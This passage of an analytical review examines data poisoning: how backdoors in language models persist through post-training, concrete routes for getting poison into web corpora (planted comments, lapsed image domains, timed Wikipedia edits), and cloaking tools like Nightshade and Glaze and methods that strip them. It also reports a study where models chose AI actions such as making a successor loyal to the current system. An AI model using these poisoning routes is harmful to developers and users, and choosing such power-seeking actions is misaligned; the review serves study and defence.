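Part of the disagreement may come from the length of pretraining. The models had been trained on very different amounts of text relative to their size when post-training began.

| Study | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 100 billion | 166 to 14 |
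| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 100 billion | 167 to 25 |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 2.6 to 52 billion | about 40 throughout |

Hu and colleagues trained each model on a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, so the smallest got almost seven times as much text per parameter as the largest. An apparent effect of size could therefore be partly an effect of training length. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* gives this some support, finding that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with size.

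The preference study avoids that problem but has another, because its larger models also trained on more text. The poisoning rate was the same for all of them, so the largest saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet it kept a smaller share of the planted preference. All the models had the same fine-tuning recipe, so the largest had the least fine-tuning relative to its earlier training. If clean data simply diluted the poison, larger models would keep more of the preference. A more likely reason for the observed trend is that larger models learn more from the same fine-tuning examples, including whatever displaces the preference.

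Separating these influences would require holding model size constant, varying the length of pretraining, and measuring the backdoor after identical post-training. None of these studies did this. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes trained on the same number of tokens.

### Does post-training correct only what it exercises?

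The local-share argument suggests that post-training examples change a model's predictions mainly in the situations they cover. Post-training should therefore correct the behaviours it exercises and leave others unchanged. A backdoor with a rare trigger should be especially likely to survive, because no clean example contains the trigger.

Poisoned behavior seems more likely to survive later training that doesn't target it. After safety training, Zhang and colleagues' models still produced gibberish in response to a rare trigger, but they no longer complied with harmful requests, which the training data addressed. In Souly and colleagues' simulated alignment, a modest number of examples targeting German answers greatly weakened a backdoor that made the model answer in German.

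Data that nobody intended as an attack also provides supporting evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) examined whether stories and articles about AI systems influence how a language model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. For some models, they added synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts as its developers would want. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current system's goals.

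Before post-training, the standard model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. After both went through identical fine-tuning and DPO, the figures were 34% and 9% with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information, and did not target the deception and power-seeking in the test. The hypothesis therefore correctly predicts that pretraining's influence would last.

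However, 1% is ten times the highest rate in the poisoning studies above, and the synthetic documents made up an even larger share of the text on related topics. Tice and colleagues' keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents as about AI or menacing non-human characters. If those documents were of average length, the synthetic ones made up roughly a tenth of all such text, and probably much more of the text about AI systems making this kind of decision. The study shows that pretraining can still affect behaviour after post-training, but it is weak evidence that a tiny share of the pretraining data can do so.

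The paper also reports a result that doesn't fit the hypothesis. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly to another model's training data raised its rate of harmful choices only from 45% to 51%, and after the same untargeted post-training it made fewer harmful choices than the standard model. When the researchers added such documents only late in pretraining, the increase could outlast post-training. The hypothesis doesn't cover this difference, which seems to depend on timing. Timing mattered less for the beneficial documents. A model that received them only in the last billion tokens, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that received them throughout.

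Other findings count against the hypothesis more directly. Training on harmless instructions erased the backdoor in Llama, even though those instructions contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests. General chat and safety examples removed most of the planted preferences between companies, though probably few of them compared Boeing with Airbus. In Hu and colleagues' agents, the rare string had far less effect than the ordinary-text trigger, although clean examples are less likely to contain the rare string.

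The last comparison is not entirely fair, because the two triggers appeared in different kinds of requests. The rare string came with everyday command-line tasks, which have a definite right answer and resemble many of the fine-tuning examples. The other trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where the harmful command was less out of place. Clean fine-tuning probably gave the agent a stronger competing response to the command-line tasks, even though it never included the trigger. To explain the backdoors that lasted, Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean post-training can teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting a false association that it learned as fact.

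The hypothesis therefore needs a broader account of what post-training exercises. An example can affect a backdoor by training a different response to a similar request, or by changing weights that the backdoor also uses. A rare trigger protects the backdoor from direct contradiction but not from these indirect effects. This doesn't explain why the gibberish attack persisted on ordinary instructions, which post-training had taught the models to answer properly. It may have persisted because it is simple. The model only has to recognise the trigger and can ignore the rest of the prompt, whereas a useful answer to a harmful request depends on both.

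### Into the next model

When a developer trains a new model from scratch, whether the effect returns depends on whether the altered items are still in the data, not on the old model's post-training. Developers usually draw on stored copies of the web, so a page can remain available for training long after its author deletes it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that one archive, Common Crawl, supplies 97% of the documents available for the open corpus Dolma 3, and all of those in the corpora DCLM and FineWeb. A poisoned page in that archive could therefore have reached both Hu and colleagues, who trained on FineWeb, and Tice and colleagues, who trained on DCLM.

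Wikipedia can preserve alterations in the same way. It regularly publishes a complete copy of its articles for download. Zhang and colleagues note that a malicious edit that is online when the copy is made stays in it, even if volunteers soon correct the article. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so a model may also be trained on the edit more than once.

The effect of the same items on the next model depends on their purpose. If 250 poisoned documents remain in the archive and all of them enter a larger training set, they should still plant a backdoor with a rare trigger. False claims about a well-known company, or altered pictures of dogs, would have less effect than before. A developer who discovers such damage can return to an earlier version of the model, but the next training run can repeat the damage unless someone removes the pictures from the dataset.

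Altered items can also reach a new model through text that another model has written. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The preference study simulated this by inserting four kinds of poison into roughly 260 to 310 web documents each and paraphrasing them with GPT-4o-mini. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents. Random characters survived in only 1.2%, and word-for-word repetition of a question in 1.0%. With the jailbreak poison, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of cases, but the trigger in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore removes most of what these backdoors depend on, but it usually preserves false statements in fluent English.

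Developers also train new models on answers written by older ones. A backdoor is unlikely to spread visibly this way, because the older model behaves normally unless a prompt contains the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on a standard set of 300 command-line prompts, so their answers to those prompts would contain no example of it for a new model to learn from. A general bias could more easily spread, because it can show up in any answer on the subject. Likewise, an image generator that draws cats for the word "dog" would produce mislabelled training data for anyone who used its prompts as captions.

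But a new model can also pick up hidden tendencies from another model's harmless-looking answers, as happened in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues and of Draganov and colleagues. Both experiments used fine-tuning, with far larger shares of poisoned data than in the pretraining attacks, and in both the researchers had instructed the older model to behave as it did. It is still unknown whether a backdoor from a few hundred web pages could spread to a successor this way.

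## How many altered items reach the training set and survive cleaning

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers put the altered items into the training set themselves. If someone can only publish altered items on the web, a crawler has to collect them and they have to survive several rounds of cleaning, so the training set may contain far fewer than were posted.

A crawler first downloads pages, and software extracts their text, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. Deduplication removes copies. Rule-based filters then discard pages with problems such as too many symbols or too much repetition, and classifiers discard pages they score as low quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current pipeline of this kind, which starts with 245 billion raw pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the surviving text. For images, filters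 check how well each picture matches its caption, and the developer may replace the captions.

### A comment's chance of reaching the corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the inclusion probability of text that a stranger posts as a comment on someone else's web page. It multiplies the share of pages with comments, the share of planted comments that survive extraction, and the share of those that survive filtering:

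0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced real comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for the open corpus Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication made no difference.

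To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would therefore have to try about

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

But this counts pages picked at random from the crawl, and 96.6% of those have no comments. On pages with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so roughly 6,300 posted comments would be enough.

The 3.4% is also the share of all pages that show comments, and some of those pages would not accept one from a stranger. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only these pages, and they survive cleaning as often as the rest, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. The attacker would then have to go through more than 800,000 random pages to place the same 6,300 comments.

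6,300 comments would not necessarily plant a backdoor. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. A gibberish backdoor also needs random text after the trigger, and filters on symbols and word length are more likely to catch that text than the fluent sentences in this test. The threshold of 250 documents does not apply to slanted claims.

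The estimate relies on a single pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The researchers posted comments only to their own test installations of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, and these appeared in the extracted text. On live websites, protections against automated posting would stop some comments.

Paid advertisements failed as a way to get text into the corpus. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. Most slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when someone opens the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose content the crawler could not read. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

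### What the filters check

The filters assess whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model revise false claims over several rounds to help them pass, but survival did not rise significantly. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed, and the quality score in that test was almost 300 times the threshold.

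Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that cleaning can also miss the output of tools that opponents of AI have already put online. Some of these are tarpits, which lead crawlers through an endless maze of generated pages, and another, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning source code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text survived cleaning at first, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%.

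Some of this output has reached real archives. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and one tarpit page had entered FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus. Although 564 is more than twice the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, the number alone is no reason to expect a change in any model. A backdoor needs documents that all teach the same response to the same trigger, and generated mazes and assorted coding errors don't do this.

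Stricter rules would also remove good text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that widely used rule-based filters, at their usual settings, removed a lot of high-quality technical material. Its pipeline therefore sorts pages by subject, cleans each group differently, and applies no quality classifier to mathematical pages. An altered page's chance of inclusion thus depends on its subject as well as on the developer.

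Deduplication matters most when an attacker posts the same item many times. It may reduce a hundred identical documents to one, so the poison count depends on the number of distinct items. The planted comments avoided this because each was part of a different article. The outcome is harder to predict for cloaked pictures, because if both the original and a cloaked copy are online, near-duplicate detection may treat them as the same picture and keep either one.

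Rewriting is more selective. In the test described in the previous section, it removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, because the instructions were to improve the English, not to check the facts. It also changed the layout, and only 34.3% of the documents with slanted claims still had them in question-and-answer form. This change could weaken poison that imitates a conversation with an assistant, even where its content survives.

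### Swapped pictures and timed edits

In 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* described two ways to exploit how people distribute large datasets. One works on the many image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so that each user has to download the pictures separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and serve a different picture from the same address. The attacker doesn't need a crawler to find the page, because the dataset already lists it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

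The researchers bought some of these lapsed domains and recorded who requested pictures from them. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign of such an attack on the two datasets they checked.

The other route was to edit a Wikipedia article just before it was copied into one of the regular snapshots. From records of past edits, the researchers estimated that such edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing and uses the best timing found in hindsight, but it also allows only one attempt per article and makes cautious assumptions about when each article is copied. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

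After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators revert bad edits. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted vandalism from 50% to 90%.

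Checking hashes can discard many harmless pictures, because resizing or re-encoding a picture also changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files from 2018. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the pictures still available.

Hashes also protect only against changes made after the dataset's builders first recorded a picture. If an artist had already applied Nightshade, the hash would match the altered file. If an illustrator later replaces an old picture on her website with a cloaked version, a downloader who checks the hashes will leave out the new file, but anyone who saved the old one still has her unprotected work.

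### Filtering out Nightshade pictures

Shan and colleagues tested several ways a developer might remove Nightshade pictures from a dataset. They used 300 altered pictures per concept and assumed the developer knew how Nightshade worked.

| Cleaning method | Altered pictures found, with 10% of clean pictures wrongly flagged | Fall in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pictures with unusually high training loss | 47% | under 5% |
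| Discard pictures that match their captions poorly | 47% | under 4% |
| Flag pictures with unusual gradients (the adjustments they would cause to the weights) | under 32% | not given |
| Replace every caption | does not apply | under 6% |

The caption-matching filter found 89% of pictures that were simply mislabelled, a much higher share than it found of Nightshade pictures. It fails on Nightshade pictures because its feature extractor differs from the image generator's, and the altered pixels have little effect on that extractor.

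Removing 47% of the altered pictures leaves 159 out of 300, still more than the 100 that corrupted a concept in the earlier tests. If there had been only 100 at the start, 53 would have remained, close to the number that gave a success rate of 70 to 80%. The filters therefore had little effect partly because Shan and colleagues started with 300 altered pictures.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle for the developer. In an update of 100,000 pictures that includes 100 altered ones, such a filter would discard 47 of the altered pictures and about 9,990 clean ones. Shan and colleagues note that clean pictures with high loss are often unusual ones that help a generator handle rare cases. Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples also supports keeping such pictures.

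Developers would also struggle to detect altered pictures by watching for a sudden increase in pictures of one concept, because concept frequencies ordinarily vary between samples. When Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random samples of 500,000 pictures from one large dataset, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 altered pictures changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%.

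Re-captioning has little effect on Nightshade pictures, whose captions were already accurate. It doesn't remove a cloak either, because it doesn't change the pixels. It also gives attackers another target, the captioning model. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) changed about 1.2% of each image and made captioning models produce a caption he chose 94 to 96% of the time. Wu and colleagues' poisoning of image generators relied on the same kind of weakness.

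### Detecting and removing the alteration itself

These filters look for side effects of poisoning. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise the alteration directly. Nightshade and Glaze are free to download, so a developer can run them on ordinary pictures to produce as many before-and-after pairs as needed. From these pairs, the network learns to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the pattern the tool added.

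*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the next steps. LightShed computes the Shannon entropy of the reconstructed pattern,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the pattern that has the value k. A completely blank pattern has an entropy of zero. If H exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern from it. The method works because existing tools add patterns that are more regular than the pictures themselves.

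In testing, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate it would miss two of every 10,000 altered pictures, whereas the best of Shan and colleagues' filters would miss 5,300. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removed the alterations effectively, and that a single network can recognise pictures altered by several different tools. These results depend on having examples of a tool's output, which developers would not have for a private or entirely new tool. The team shares its code only for research, but other developers could build something similar from the published method.

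*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), by the makers of Glaze and Nightshade, argued that the IMPRESS removal method had little effect unless the artist was a famous historical figure whose work the generator had already learned. Later, another group removed Glaze's cloak by adding random noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an image generator. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which they said was more resistant. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results from a removal network trained against that version.

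Updates to cloaking tools can't protect copies already in circulation. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, point out that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, while cloak-removal tools keep improving. They also found that specialised tools are often unnecessary. A general-purpose image generator, prompted in plain words to remove noise, weakened or removed all six kinds of protection they tested.

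Pleimling and colleagues tested one of these, Mist, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 cloaked Van Gogh paintings and checking whether a classifier recognised his style in the results. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3% of images when the paintings had not been cleaned, 48.2% after cleaning with a specialised tool, and 74.6% after cleaning with the general-purpose generator FLUX. Even after cleaning with FLUX, he was its first guess for only 4.1% of images, so the imitation was far from complete. The Glaze team's objection also applies to artists like Van Gogh.

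LightShed did poorly on Mist in a separate test with pictures of cats. Participants compared images from a generator trained on uncloaked pictures with images from one trained on pictures cleaned by LightShed, and preferred the first generator's images in over 85% of comparisons. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist's cloak. However, participants showed no significant preference between images from the generator trained on uncloaked pictures and images from one trained on cloaked, uncleaned pictures. LightShed may therefore have damaged the pictures rather than left the cloak in place. The study had only 15 participants, too few to settle the question.

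Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make protection more durable by including the removal step when designing the cloak. When they tried this with a tool that protects photographs of faces, only 17% of the images kept their protection. They did not test Nightshade or Glaze, so their results are not direct evidence that a general-purpose generator can clean a Nightshade picture.

### Discarding a picture or cleaning it

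Shan and colleagues argue that artists would benefit even if developers could detect every Nightshade picture. A developer who discards these pictures isn't training on them, so the alteration works as a "do-not-train" filter and achieves the artist's original aim of keeping her work out of the model. Shan said of such filtering that "we also win in those cases" (interview in Keegan, 2023, *Meet Nightshade*).

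The argument assumes that the developer discards what it detects. The table shows the results for 1,000 Nightshade pictures that reach a developer, assuming that removing the alteration fully restores them. The figures are rounded to the nearest picture and use Shan and colleagues' best detection rate and LightShed's detection rate.

| Developer's response | Discarded | Used in altered form | Used as clean pictures |
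|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Finds 47% and discards them | 470 | 530 | 0 |
| Finds 99.98% and discards them | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds 99.98% and removes the alteration | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the third row, Nightshade no longer corrupts the model, but it still keeps the artist's work out of the training set. In the last row it does neither, and the developer trains on her pictures as though she had never altered them. The same software that detects the alteration can also remove it. This is why Foerster warned, in a University of Cambridge statement, that artists are still at risk.

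Whether a developer discards altered pictures or cleans them depends on cost and on how much it wants those pictures. Ben Zhao, who works on Nightshade with Shan, told Scientific American that the expense of cleaning and filtering scraped data could persuade companies to pay for licensed images instead. His argument was more plausible when filters missed half the altered pictures and threw out a tenth of the clean ones. A detector as accurate as LightShed removes much of that expense, although the developer still has to run it on every picture.

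The "do-not-train" argument is fairly strong for a company with 600 million pictures, which loses almost nothing by discarding a thousand. It is weakest when someone wants a particular artist's work. A hobbyist who has found only fifteen pictures by an illustrator, all cloaked, would have nothing to train on if he discarded them, so he has a strong reason to clean them.

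## Hiding an artist's work when only some of it is protected

A hobbyist who can find uncloaked pictures by an illustrator can train on those alone, without removing the cloaks from the others. A few poisoned pictures can outweigh many clean ones because the model learns something false from each. Cloaking, even when it works perfectly, only keeps the model from learning from the cloaked picture, so it can't cancel what the model learns from the artist's other pictures.

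Suppose an artist perfectly hides a fraction c of her works, so that training on them no longer moves the weights. The slope of the average loss over all her works is then

(1 − c) × (slope from her plain works) + c × 0.

For any c below 1, this is zero exactly where the slope from the plain works is zero. If she hides 90% of her works, the best weights are still those that fit the other 10%, but the model has fewer pictures to learn them from. Her protection therefore depends on how many pictures the model needs to learn a style.

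### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Researchers have long known how to add noise to a picture that increases a network's error. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did the opposite. Their "error-minimising" noise brings the loss on a training picture close to zero, so the picture hardly changes the weights. They compute the noise by solving a two-level problem:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε.

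Here x is a picture, y its label, δ the noise, L the loss and f_θ a stand-in network with weights θ. The limit ε was 8/255, so the noise could shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The procedure trains the stand-in network on the noisy pictures for a few steps, then holds the weights fixed and adjusts the noise to lower the loss further. It repeats these two stages until the network's error rate falls below a chosen value.

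Huang and colleagues tested the noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added it to different fractions of the training pictures, chosen at random, and measured the trained network's accuracy on clean test pictures. For comparison, they trained networks on the clean training pictures alone.

| Training pictures with noise | Accuracy after training on all pictures | Accuracy after training on the clean ones only |
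|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | none left |

Protecting 80% of the pictures lowers the network's accuracy by 8 percentage points, and protecting the remaining 20% lowers it by another 67. At 80% coverage, the 10,000 pictures still clean are enough for the network to learn most of what it would learn from the full set. Training on the noisy, protected pictures as well makes it 2.5 points more accurate than training on the clean ones alone.

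Protection can benefit some people even when others don't take part. When Huang and colleagues put the noise on every picture of a bird and on nothing else, the network failed to recognise birds but learned the other nine classes normally. In a larger test, they protected all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset, about 0.5% of the people in it, and left the other 10,525 people unprotected. The trained network recognised the protected people in new photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others.

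Huang and colleagues also found a limit to this protection in the same experiment. They tested whether the network could tell if two photographs showed the same person, which it can do by comparing facial features without identifying anyone. The network had learned from the unprotected photographs what distinguishes one face from another, so it still did this well for the protected people, though less well than for the rest. An image generator likewise learns how to draw by training on everyone's pictures, so someone copying an artist has to teach it only what is particular to that artist.

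The noise also has a known countermeasure, adversarial training. During training, the trainer adds the most damaging small noise they can find to each picture, which forces the network to rely on features that survive such changes. This raised accuracy on fully protected CIFAR-10 pictures to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) attributes the protection's failure to noise that minimises the ordinary loss but not the adversarial loss, and proposes noise that minimises the adversarial loss.

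### Glaze and partly cloaked portfolios

Glaze, which the Nightshade team released in March 2023, works on image generators and tries to mislead them about style. An artist can't easily specify which features of a picture make up her style, so Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, identify them indirectly. The software first has an image generator redraw her picture x in a different style T, for example as a Van Gogh oil painting. The subject and composition stay roughly the same, so the two versions differ mainly in style. It then searches for a cloak δ that minimises

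‖F(x + δ) − F(Ω(x, T))‖² + α × max(LPIPS − p, 0).

Ω(x, T) is the picture x redrawn in style T. F is the feature extractor and LPIPS is the measure of visible change, as in the Nightshade method. The second term penalises a cloak whose visible change exceeds p, and α sets the size of the penalty. Glaze picks T at random from styles fairly far from the artist's own, and works best if she uses the same T for all her pictures. At p = 0.05, more than 92% of the 1,156 artists in a survey were willing to post the cloaked versions.

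The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about two dozen pictures per artist and asked artists to rate the resulting imitations. The artists rated the protection successful more than 93% of the time when every training picture had a cloak, and less than 5% of the time when none did. When only a quarter of the pictures had cloaks, they still rated it successful 87.2% of the time.

This looks much better than the results for unlearnable examples, where noise on 20% of the pictures made almost no difference. One reason is that Glaze does more than hide a work. Each cloaked picture also pushes the generator towards T, counteracting the plain pictures. Success is also judged differently. A classifier can be slightly less confident that a picture shows a bird and still label it correctly, but a generator that gets a style slightly wrong produces a visible blend, which an artist may reasonably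 call a failed imitation.

The Glaze paper asks for cloaks on only "a portion" of the pictures a copier uses, not on most of them as the Nightshade paper has it, but a quarter is the lowest share for which it quotes a success rate. Many artists would take more than a year to reach even that. In the survey, just over 40% of artists with work online expected to post new pieces in a year equal to more than 25% of what they already had there. At exactly 25%, an artist who cloaks everything new has a coverage after one year of

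0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%.

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that copiers have already downloaded many works by established artists. Because these artists' styles tend to be stable, copiers can imitate them using only pictures from before Glaze existed. Those artists have to rely on art websites to let them opt out or remove their work. The problem is smaller for artists whose style is still changing. More than 81% of the artists surveyed said their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less worried about theft of their old style.

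### Copying a style from cloaked pictures

Even complete coverage helps only if the cloaks work. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and a third tool, Anti-DreamBooth, in the best case for the artist, where every picture online is cloaked. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures by each, first with the pictures unchanged and then after applying each of four methods for weakening the cloak. The most effective method was "noisy upscaling", the noise-and-enlarge attack from the previous section.

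For each artist and method, the researchers generated pictures from ten prompts. Five online workers then compared each picture with one from a generator fine-tuned on the same artist's uncloaked work. The success rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the worker preferred the imitation made from cloaked pictures. A rate of 50% means the cloak made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it nearly always spoiled the imitation.

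After noisy upscaling, the median artist's rate was above 40% for all three tools. It was similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the Glaze team's objection that the earlier IMPRESS attack worked only for famous painters doesn't apply here. Glaze often failed even without an attack. Workers preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glaze-cloaked pictures that had not been attacked, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply at most 10%. They attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning program, which they took from a public library and did not adapt to defeat cloaks. This also casts doubt on the 87.2% for partly cloaked portfolios, since that figure came from the original program.

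Hönig and colleagues also report that a copier who tries all four methods and keeps the best picture for each prompt gets results as good as those from uncloaked work. This comparison favours the copier, who gets four attempts at each prompt while the uncloaked baseline gets one. The workers who judged the pictures were not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. But customers are not usually artists, so the workers' opinion is relevant to whether an imitation could take commissions from an illustrator.

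The Glaze team confirmed that the attack considerably weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They said it also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured art, because the generator replaces many of the original pixels with estimates. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are more vulnerable. The team released version 2.1 in response to the attack and has since released version 2.2, which adds support for newer graphics cards, according to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

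They disagree mainly about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compare their tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues answer that a cloak can leave an artist worse off if she posts work she would otherwise have kept private. For an artist who has to post her portfolio anyway, the Glaze team's argument is stronger, since a cloak has little downside for her and stops at least some copiers. But artists who might otherwise withhold work are not rare, since 53% of the artists in the Glaze survey who post online expected to reduce or remove their work there because of AI.

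An average success rate is also a poor guide to how well a method will protect an individual artist's pictures. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six protection methods at nine strengths to 300 artworks and fine-tuned a generator on each protected work separately. The six did not include Glaze, but they did include *StyleGuard* (2025), a later tool that its developers tested against noisy upscaling. The same method at the same strength protected some works well and others hardly at all, and a work that was hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

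Kang and colleagues set their lower threshold at the point where human raters judged that about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When they applied one method at one strength to every work, with a moderate limit on visible change, 17.8% of the works fell short of this threshold on one measure of style. Choosing the method and strength for each work from a quick prediction reduced this to 3.8%. An artist can therefore have fewer effectively protected works than cloaked files. When the imitator used a strong cleaning method, no choice of protection protected many of the works.

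### A published cloak cannot change

An artist has only one chance to protect a picture, a problem that predates Glaze. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) described it for Fawkes and LowKey, which cloak personal photographs so that a face-recognition system trained on them fails to recognise the person later. The trainer can keep a downloaded photograph and choose a method afterwards, so its cloak has to defeat every model that anyone builds while the photograph is still useful.

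The trainer can exploit this in two ways. One is to run the public cloaking tool on other people's photographs and teach a model to treat the cloaked and uncloaked versions alike. In a test with celebrity photographs, an ordinary model failed to recognise cloaked users 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After this extra training, it recognised cloaked users as well as anyone else. The other way is to wait for a model that the cloaks weren't designed to defeat. An updated version of Fawkes had a 100% success rate against the model its developers had targeted, but failed against a model that had come out a month before the update.

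Updating the tool doesn't improve the protection on older photographs. When a user had cloaked half of her pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with the updated one, that same targeted model had an error rate of 6%. A single uncloaked photograph also greatly weakened the protection. The system identifies a new photograph by finding the most similar one in its collection, so one good match is enough to identify her, however many cloaked pictures the collection contains. A trainer can also avoid cloaks by using only photographs from before the first tools appeared.

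How far this carries over to art is disputed. Shan and colleagues tried the same extra training against Glaze, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. They explain that training a generator to ignore cloaks also makes its pictures worse, whereas a face-recognition system only has to choose the right name. That is a good reason to doubt this countermeasure, but not to doubt the argument about timing. Noisy upscaling used tools that existed before the cloaks did, and a copier can wait five years and use the best method available then on pictures posted today. Glaze's website cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and says the tool is not a permanent solution.

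The Glaze team expect artists to cloak their pictures again with each new version of Glaze, but this doesn't protect copies that someone has already saved. An artist's unprotected works can also help someone remove the cloaks from the others. In *BridgePure* (2024), researchers ran five or ten unprotected paintings by an artist through the public tools to get before-and-after pairs. These pairs were enough to train a network that removed the visible effects of Glaze and Mist from 20 others.

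### What removing an artist does to a base model

Most of the tests above concern fine-tuning, where a copier has chosen one artist to imitate. A base model learns from millions of pictures at once, which raises the question of what hiding an artist's work could achieve even if it worked perfectly. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured this by comparing a generated image with the one the model would have produced if it had never trained on a given artist's works.

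Retraining a model without each artist would take far too much computation. Dai and Gifford instead train a group of small diffusion models on different, overlapping parts of the data and average their predictions. They train a different combination of these models on each artist's works. To remove an artist, they drop every model trained on her work and generate the image again from the same random noise. Because the combinations are all different but the same size, each of the other artists still has at least one remaining model trained on their work. With 12 models, there are 924 ways to choose six, so 12 would in principle be enough for the 744 artists in one of their examples.

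They call the largest change that any single removal causes the counterfactual radius:

CR(y) = max over i of d(y, yᵢ),

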